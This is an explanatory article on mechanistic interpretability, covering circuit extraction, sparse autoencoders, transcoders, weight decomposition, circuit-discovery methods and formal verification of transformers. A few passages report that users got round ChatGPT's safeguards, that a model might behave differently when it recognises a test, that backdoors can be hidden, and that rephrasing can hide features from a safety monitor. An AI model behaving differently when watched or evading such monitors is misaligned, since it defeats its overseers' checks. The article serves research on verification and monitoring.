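# Extracting Algorithms from Language Models as Explicit Circuits and Verifying Them

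## What it means to extract an algorithm from a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. The network thereby acquires methods that no programmer wrote, such as methods for adding two numbers or matching brackets. Extracting an algorithm means recovering such a method in explicit form, first as a small part of the network and then, where possible, as an ordinary program that a person can read and a computer can run without the model. Verifying it means showing that the network uses the recovered method and that the method gives the right answer on every input of a stated kind.

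Extracting an algorithm from a language model is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally to produce their outputs. Proofs about the extracted algorithm draw on formal verification, a branch of computer science that uses deduction to establish properties of programs and chips. Most complete successes so far involve small models, narrow tasks, or models that researchers altered to make a proof possible.

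### How a transformer arrives at its next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use widely, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model turns each token and its position in the text into a vector, a list of numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries.

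Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to the vector at each position. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including it, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions to the vector at the current position. Which positions a head reads from is therefore separate from what it copies, and researchers often study the two separately. An MLP works on each position independently. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

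Since each component only adds, the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting value and the output of every head and MLP. This makes it possible to ask what one component contributed, and to remove that contribution and see what changes, an operation known as ablation. (The sum is less tidy than it sounds, because most models also rescale the vector before each component reads it.)

At the last position the model converts the final vector *r* into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit:

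logit(t) = u(t) · r + c(t)

Here u(t) is a learned vector for token t, and c(t) is a constant, which is zero in many models. A further function turns the logits into probabilities. The model ranks token s above token t exactly when (u(s) − u(t)) · r + c(s) − c(t) is positive. The choice between two tokens therefore depends on r only along a single direction in the 768-dimensional space, u(s) − u(t), and one can trace which heads and MLPs pushed r along it.

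### In the weights, or in the written text

A forward pass is one run from input tokens to logits. An algorithm can be stored entirely in the weights and run within a single pass, which limits how many sequential steps it can take. The smallest GPT-2 can make at most 24 successive additions to the residual stream, 12 by attention and 12 by MLPs, however hard the question.

The algorithm can also run over the many passes a model makes as it generates text. In each pass, the model picks a token and appends it to the input, then runs again on the longer text. A model that multiplies two long numbers by writing out the partial products carries out a bit of the algorithm in each pass and keeps the intermediate results in the text. Researchers call such text, which the model writes before the answer and reads back as it continues, a chain of thought. In a standard transformer, earlier passes affect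 later ones only through the text. Implementations store earlier activations to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.

These two cases call for different evidence. The steps inside a forward pass are vectors, which are hard to interpret, but an experimenter can measure and edit them at will. The steps of a chain of thought are in English, so a reader can follow them, but they may not have determined the answer.

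### Closing a quotation

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a small task to show what a checkable claim about a transformer looks like. The task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it. After *She said, "come in*, the right mark is a double quotation mark. A checkable claim about how a transformer does this has three parts.

The domain is the declared set of inputs to which the claim applies. For a simple version of the task, let it contain every prompt up to some fixed length that has exactly one quotation mark, single or double, and no apostrophes. The output is restricted to two candidate tokens, the single mark and the double mark. All other logits drop out of the comparison, so the model may well consider *and* the likeliest next token; the claim concerns only which of the two marks it ranks higher. The specification is a precise statement of what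 the output must be for each input in the domain, and here it fits on one line:

```python
def spec(prompt): return '"' if '"' in prompt else "'"
```

The line is correct only because the domain excludes nested quotations. In *"He told me 'wait*, the inner quotation has to close first, with a single mark, but the function returns a double mark. Covering nested quotations would require a different specification.

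Somani's domain for a GPT-2-sized model is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each mark, with no claim about anything outside it. Somani acknowledges that a list this short can be checked by running every prompt. A proof is useful when there are too many cases to run, such as when checking that every small change to the final vector leaves the choice of mark unchanged. Domains also quickly become too large to enumerate, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows around 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens.

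### Model, circuit, program, specification

Going from a trained network to a proof involves four objects, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mistaking a result about one for a result about another.

| Object | What it is | In the quotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network with all its weights | A transformer the size of GPT-2 |
| Circuit | A part of the model's computation, given as components and the connections between them, that someone claims produces one behaviour | A few heads and MLPs between the opening mark and the two logits |
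| Program | A symbolic description of an algorithm that runs on its own, without the model | "Look back for the latest quotation mark and return it" |
| Specification | What the output must be for each input in the domain | The line of code above |

Programs and specifications are easy to confuse because both can be code, and in Somani's framework one reference program serves as both. But two different programs can meet the same specification. One might look back for the latest quotation mark and copy it, while another might read the prompt from left to right and track which quotations are still open. If every prompt contains only one quotation mark, both programs always meet the specification, but at most one of them describes what the network does. Given *"He called it 'odd' and left*, the look-back program returns a single quotation mark and the tracking program returns a double one.

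Write M(x), C(x), P(x) and S(x) for the mark that the model, the circuit, the program and the specification give on prompt x. A guarantee about the model's choice of mark, if it goes by way of the program, needs three equations to hold for every x in the domain:

M(x) = C(x),  C(x) = P(x),  P(x) = S(x)

The last equation is usually the easiest to prove because it compares two pieces of code, but on its own it establishes nothing about the neural network. The equations that involve the network tend to fail on a few untested inputs. In one of Somani's trials, a circuit for the related task of matching brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A quotation circuit selected on 768 prompts missed one of 512 new ones, which is enough to disprove a claim about all inputs.

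The three equations compare only answers, so they can all be true even if the extracted object and the model reach those answers differently. Faithfulness is the degree to which an extracted object computes what the model computes, and in the same way. Somani points out that a circuit optimised only to match the reference program may solve the task by a method the intact model does not use. The circuit that Somani finally proved correct at GPT-2 scale belongs to a rebuilt model, in which a program replaces an attention head.

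In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, so a proof that uses real numbers is about a different object. Somani's proofs use exact fractions. Numerical tests, which are weaker than proofs, connect them to the running code.

### The proposal to turn learned algorithms into verified code

Extracting an algorithm takes much more work than testing a model, but tests cover only the inputs someone tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper adds two harder cases: a model that recognises the test environment and behaves differently there, and a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. With an explicit algorithm, one can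 reason about a whole domain at once, including inputs nobody thought of.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a safety strategy on extracting algorithms from neural networks. They want powerful AI systems to run as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Producing it takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. For many tasks, neural networks already discover algorithms better than people do, but in a form nobody can read. They therefore propose that a second AI system with full access to the trained network should convert what the network has learned into code. They suggest practice problems with known answers, such as a network trained on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, from which a tool would have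 to recover the sorting method.

Their argument that little would be lost in the conversion depends on distinguishing how a network learns from how it runs. Networks learn well because their output varies smoothly with their weights, so training can improve them in small steps, which a search through all possible programs can't do. Once trained, a network is only one way to execute a computation, and conventional code might execute it as fast. This is plausible for sorting but a conjecture for what a large language model does. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

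Extraction plays a smaller role in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. They ask for a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee relative to both. They list distilling learned algorithms into verifiable code as one way to help the verifier, citing Michaud and colleagues' *Opening the AI black box* (2024). A guarantee could in principle cover a system whose internal workings remain opaque.

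The main objection is that nobody knows how to specify "does no harm" in code. The quotation-mark task can be specified in a line of code because it takes place entirely inside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework faces this difficulty. They note that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and that a measurable proxy can stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only relocates the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He cites Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that DNA synthesis machines should operate only with a proof of safety, which he thinks would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

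Defenders have several answers. Dalrymple and colleagues would start with properties that are easy to specify, such as that no one can log into a computer without valid credentials, and they note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Martinez Suñe, in an online discussion of the proposal, adds that the framework does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model might include only the constraint that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Many possible worlds fit that model, and a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the real one.

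Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would check against that list. This specification is workable, but much narrower than the 2023 paper's goal of biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. He also conceded in the comment that direct formal verification of transformers is unlikely to be practical, and said he hopes instead for "gatekeepers" that check a proof attached to each proposed action. Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced, complaining that advocates use well-understood closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is needed.

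He has a point about the gap between those two, which no demonstration has closed so far. The missing specifications limit what one could do with a verified algorithm, but they don't prevent anyone from extracting one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raises a separate doubt about the proofs. This nonprofit hopes to use knowledge of a network's internals to check its behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that strict proofs will not scale to large networks, because they must allow for the worst case of every incidental interaction between parts. ARC works on estimates instead.

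The work has a rough order. Researchers first choose the units in which to describe the computation, since single neurons often respond to unrelated things. They then isolate the circuit for one behaviour and, if it is simple enough, reduce it to a short program. Next, they intervene on the model to test whether it uses that program. Until they have done this, there is little point in proving that the program meets its specification or estimating how often the model will fail. Reasoning in text comes last because it involves many forward passes, and because for most of what a model writes, nobody has a specification as short as the one for quotation marks, or any specification at all.

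## Choosing the units a circuit is written in

Anyone looking for a circuit must first decide what counts as a component. A circuit made of the attention heads and MLPs in the smallest GPT-2 fits on a page, but a component such as MLP 7 contains 3,072 neurons, and the circuit doesn't show what they compute. A circuit made of neurons is more precise, but the model has 36,864 of them, and many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore built other units, mostly by training a second network to approximate the first. These units make circuits easier to read, but the approximation is never exact.

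### Heads, MLPs and neurons

Splitting a model into its own attention heads and MLPs leaves no remainder, because what they add to the residual stream is exactly what the model computes. An MLP's output can be divided further by neuron, with each neuron contributing a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

Using a model's parts as the units is difficult because one part can do several jobs and share a job with other parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer language model in which one head gives most of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally label it the "previous-token head" and put it in the circuit. But other heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens too. The paper identifies one piece of the layer's query weights and one piece of its key weights, both spread over several heads. Removing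 the interaction between these pieces made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had given those tokens much attention. A circuit that named only the previous-token head would have missed part of the mechanism.

Neurons are tangled because of superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use those if few features are active at once. For example, three features, A, B and C, can be stored in two dimensions along arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2. If only A is active, with strength 1, reading along A's arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −1/2, which a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero removes.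 But if A and B are both active with strength 1, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1, so the arrangement works only if the features rarely coincide. The two coordinates represent neurons, and each takes part in at least two features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of features. It takes the residual-stream vector *h* at one layer and position, and returns an approximation of the same vector:

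a = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h = W_dec a + b_dec + e

The list *a* is much longer than *h*, but the function φ sets most of its entries to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Training reduces the error *e* while keeping few features active, either through a penalty or by allowing only the K largest. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses an autoencoder for GPT-2 that expands 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical input. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the text that activates it.

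Leaving out the error *e* can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. The predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Researchers can restore the model's output exactly by adding *e* back at every layer, but *e* is a vector that hasn't been broken down into features. Adding it back also distorts comparisons between circuits, because a worse autoencoder leaves more information in *e*, and the circuit then needs fewer features to reproduce the behaviour.

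An autoencoder shows what information is present at a layer, but it leaves out how the layer produced it. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. It takes the vector *h′* that the MLP reads, and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream:

MLP(h′) = W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec + e

A transcoder feature therefore has two ends, a direction it reads and a direction it writes, and these give the connections of a circuit. In a cross-layer transcoder, features that read at layer *j* have a separate output vector for that layer and for every later one, so that the MLP at layer *k* is approximated by features from all layers up to *k*:

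MLP_k(h′_k) = Σ_{j≤k} W_dec^(j→k) a_j + b_k + e_k

If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, a cross-layer transcoder can describe this with one unit, which shortens the circuit. But the circuit then shows one step where the model takes several. The transcoder is also much larger, needing 78 output matrices instead of 12 for a 12-layer model. Both kinds of transcoder leave attention unchanged.

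These features may belong to the second network rather than to the model. Larger autoencoders and transcoders replace broad features with narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the four-layer model, the number of transcoder features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available, and Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones. Ladner and Althoff cite earlier findings that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that autoencoders for randomly initialised models score about as well on automatic labelling as those for trained models. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with that feature.

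### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition takes its units from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component *c* measures how far the layer's input points along v_c and writes that amount of u_c to the output. A matrix may have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

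Any matrix can be split this way in endlessly many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing. The rule is that most components should be removable on any given input. A small network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each component. The procedure then multiplies the component by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1, and trains the components so that the model's output stays the same. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 may take any strength at all. A penalty pushes all the importances towards 0. Since the unneeded components must be removable in any combination, the method can't discard two components that merely cancel each other out. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing one would not.

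The 2025 paper tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations of removals that damage the output most. They applied this method to their four-layer model with 67 million parameters and ended up using about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. When they made more components available, the number in use stayed roughly constant, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

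This method also leaves a remainder, Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, which it treats as another part it should be able to remove. Removing Δ while keeping every component at full strength raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the components marked as important raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition failed under a longer search for harmful removals, with the divergence between the original and altered predictions rising from 0.8 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. The team argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable, but the result limits how literally one can take the claim that the unimportant components play no part.

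Weight components preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, though the components still performed better on tests they had not been trained for.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got poor results on larger models with the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The team behind that method had called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their announcement post. Cao et al. decomposed one matrix in each of three models and asked a language model to pick which of five text samples did not belong with a given component. Guessing gives a score of 0.20. The earlier method scored 0.37 on GPT-2, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while Cao et al.'s own method scored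 between 0.57 and 0.68. Their method ties each component to a feature in the activations and trains the component to reproduce the output of its own matrix, whereas the earlier method learns mainly from changes in the model's final output.

This comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method, and one matrix per model is a small sample. Their method also drops the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. That requirement was the main reason to believe that the components were the model's own mechanisms. Cao and colleagues have shown, however, that their components are easier to label and edit. On Qwen-3-8B, deleting the components tied to one feature changed that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as deleting random components did.

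### Interference weights

Even with good features, reading a circuit directly off the weights can be misleading. If one feature writes along a direction *d* and a later one reads along a direction *r*, the connection between them through the residual stream has strength r · d. Researchers call this number a virtual weight because the model never stores it separately. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, the virtual weight from A to B is −1/2, even though the two features are unrelated. Connections that arise this way and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions are called interference weights.

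Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. In one example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The connection does not pass through the transcoder, so badly chosen features did not cause the interference.

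They measured two things about virtual weights. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight; a harmful weight has a negative value. Since this is expensive to compute, they also estimated effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average over inputs of Var_p(a)

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over tokens using the model's probabilities *p*. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change those probabilities. The variance is also small for a weight that boosts a token with very low probability, such as "utions".

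The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it helped. Some of the largest weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but others were pure interference. Effectiveness was a better guide, since nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

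But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, and the original model had only 2.9 million. Cutting down to that number ruined the predictions. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights had a positive average helpfulness, so a better filter would probably not shrink the circuit much. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, a more manageable 8 million, carry 90% of the total helpfulness. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, and removing many weights at once could have effects that single removals don't reveal. They conclude that the features are the obstacle and that a better set might make the same model sparse. Until someone finds such a set, interference is a reason to use attribution graphs, which trace only the connections active on a given prompt.

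### How features hold up when the wording changes

Even on a single prompt, the list of active features can be sensitive to rewording. Ladner and Althoff tested nine publicly available autoencoders and transcoders for five model families (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1). In each of a set of Wikipedia sentences, they picked a word with many meanings and made minor, medium and major changes to the text before it. The minor change replaces one word with a synonym, the medium change replaces every content word, and in the major change a language model rephrases the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after each change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

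The comparison is harsher than simply running the paraphrases. For each sentence they recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced, drew the smallest box containing all of them, and searched inside the box for the point that changed the features most. These are the overlaps they found, averaged over layers:

| Model and replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
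| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means that between four and five do. A longer search might find even lower overlaps. However, the point that the search finds may not correspond to any actual sentence, because a corner of the box can combine extremes from different paraphrases. This weakness affects the paper's opening example, in which a synonym swap in a request to "culture a sample" supposedly hides the biological features from a safety auditor. The appendix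 shows that the features vanished at a point the search found within the region defined by the swaps.

Unstable features would be no fault of the replacement network if the model's own computation changed just as much. So Ladner and Althoff also measured how far each replacement can drift from the model. The gap δ is the largest error in any coordinate, anywhere in the box *B*. For a transcoder,

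|MLP(h′) − TC(h′)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for all h′ in B

and for an autoencoder the vector *h* itself takes the place of the MLP's output. A verifier pushes the whole box through both networks at once, enclosing the result at each step in a slightly larger region, and so obtains a value that δ provably cannot exceed. A search for bad points gives a value that δ must at least reach.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proven limit was typically below 1, about as much as the altered inputs moved the model's own activations. Both limits grew in later layers, so the replacements themselves get worse there, and looser bounds from the verifier don't fully explain the growth. How much a gap matters depends on what the model does next. Ignoring the final rescaling, an error at the last layer can shift the score difference between tokens *s* and *t* by up to δ times the sum of the absolute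 entries of u(s) − u(t). With 768 entries, even a modest δ can change which token scores higher.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the region that the verifier computes. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the number of active features dropped from 74 to 14, but accuracy on unaltered sentences also fell somewhat. In further tests, the median limit after retraining was still about 50, in boxes that typically extended only 0.7 in each direction. For boxes extending 0.01 in each direction, retraining worsened the limit from 11 to 30.

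The feature lists hardly became more stable, and only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. Some of the features presumably should have changed, and the overlap scores don't separate those changes from the replacement's errors. The certified gap doesn't have this ambiguity, but it covers only one layer at a time. Chaining the layers into a guarantee for the whole model would need larger boxes, about five times larger at layer 6.

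### Which units to use

For a proof about a particular network, its own heads, MLPs and neurons are the safest units, because they leave out none of the computation and so there is no error to bound. Somani's circuits for quotation marks and brackets use heads and MLPs. The vagueness of these units matters less when the claim is only about which answer the network outputs.

Autoencoder and transcoder features suit the earlier stage of forming a hypothesis about what a large model is doing. Researchers who build a circuit from these features should report how much of the effect runs through the error terms, and they should test any hypothesis on the original model. Relying only on a list of active features for safety monitoring would be unwise on present evidence, particularly if someone has a motive to rephrase a request to avoid detection.

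Weight components are the better choice for attention that spans several heads and for editing the model. So far, the evidence that they are true mechanisms comes from toy networks and one small language model. If the model can be trained from scratch, another option is to force most of its weights to zero. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated test could explain 17–35% of the remaining weights in such models, compared with 5–9% of the weights in ordinary ones.

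## Cutting the model down to the circuit for one behaviour

Whatever units researchers choose, most contribute little to any one behaviour, so the next step is to find the ones that matter. Researchers start by choosing a task and a way to score the model's output. A popular task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*. The right answer is "Mary", and the usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

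Researchers then represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the units. An edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Cutting an edge leaves both nodes running but removes the first node's output from the second node's input. The circuit is what remains after they cut everything that isn't needed to maintain the score.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state this as an optimisation problem. For a full graph G and a circuit C, it is to minimise

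average over prompts of D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃) ), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ s

Here x is the prompt, x̃ is an altered prompt that supplies values for the removed parts, D measures how far the circuit's predictions diverge from the full model's, and s is the share of edges that must be removed. Many methods replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise D + λ|C|. A larger λ gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. No single value of λ is correct, so the size of a published circuit depends partly on how much error the researchers accepted.

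### What replaces a removed part

The components downstream of a cut still need some number to read, and each choice of number carries an assumption.

Zero ablation assumes that an output of zero carries no information, which can be false. If a neuron normally outputs 5 and drops to 0 when a rare word appears, setting it to 0 signals that the rare word is present. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts, on the assumption that only departures from the average carry information. But if a component always outputs either 1 or −1, equally often, its average is 0, a value the rest of the network never normally receives from it.

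Resampled ablation replaces a component's value with the one it has on another input, so the replacement is a value the model actually produces. Usually the other input is a minimally changed prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. This assumes that the two prompts differ in everything the circuit needs to compute, because whatever they share stays in place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a Python example in which a model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so this kind of ablation misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. They found that ablating this way made good scores much easier to get and produced worse circuits. Drawing the replacement from unrelated training text is stricter, and their circuits had more trouble passing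 that test than passing one with mean ablation.

### From greedy removal to learned masks

The best-known circuit for IOI, which Wang and colleagues worked out largely by hand in 2022, has 26 of GPT-2's attention heads. Testing every possible circuit is infeasible, because with 144 heads and 12 MLPs as nodes there are 2^156 candidates, or about 10^47.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a greedy algorithm. It cuts the edges one at a time and leaves each one out if the output hardly changes. This takes at least one run of the model per edge, and testing the edges in a different order can give a different circuit.

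Attribution patching is faster because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the score. The estimate is inexact because it treats the rest of the network as linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the method underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 head by a factor of 4.4. On a number-comparison task, the method recovered 70% of the five most important heads, and a correction for curvature raised this to 83%.

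Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, returned to the optimisation problem and solved it by training a mask for each edge. The mask mixes the edge's original message with the replacement. Gradient descent tunes all the masks together, so edges are judged in combination rather than one by one. The training aims to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's, and each mask ends up either keeping or removing its edge.

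Learned masks can still miss backup paths. Suppose two paths do the same job and either is enough. Cutting one changes nothing, so any method that rewards small circuits will drop one of them. Chen and colleagues call this an OR gate, and found that greedy search and learned masks recover only part of such gates, while gradient estimates miss them entirely. The reverse experiment, which starts from the altered prompt and restores the original activations, finds both paths because restoring either one brings the behaviour back. But it misses AND gates, where both paths are necessary and restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both experiments and compare the edges that each one finds.

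GPT-2's IOI circuit has backups of this kind. Its "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and other heads take over if the name movers are disabled. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced each group's activations and measured how much the score fell. It fell by 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which would make the backups look like the main mechanism. When they also held samples of the later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, with a fall of 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

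### Which searches are intractable

There is also a theoretical reason to use these shortcuts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many exact versions of the search are intractable. Their proofs concern MLPs with single neurons as units, so they are relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers.

| What to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
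|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most *u* neurons whose patched values force a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A working circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete means that a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, here by running it, but no known algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still. If the circuit must match the model on all possible inputs, even checking a proposal means ruling out every counterexample. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and for approximate solutions, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons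 of the smallest one.

The problem in the last row of the table is easy because only at least one neuron in the circuit has to be indispensable. One can remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit reproduces the output and can't do so without that neuron, but many of its other neurons may be superfluous, since they haven't been tested. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC in effect solves this easier problem, which would explain why its circuits are often useful but neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

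These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't. They also note that the NP-complete versions can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Nearly everyone else uses heuristics and compares them by experiment.

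### Current standings

The main comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025). It covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions on four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark scores a circuit by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the altered prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Each method must supply circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark then plots f against size and computes two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

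Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, compared the methods submitted to a competition on this benchmark. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
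| Attribution patching, altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Nikankin and colleagues add a filter that discards edges whose effect is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Their entry was excellent on IOI and poor on multiple choice with Llama. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depends on the metric.

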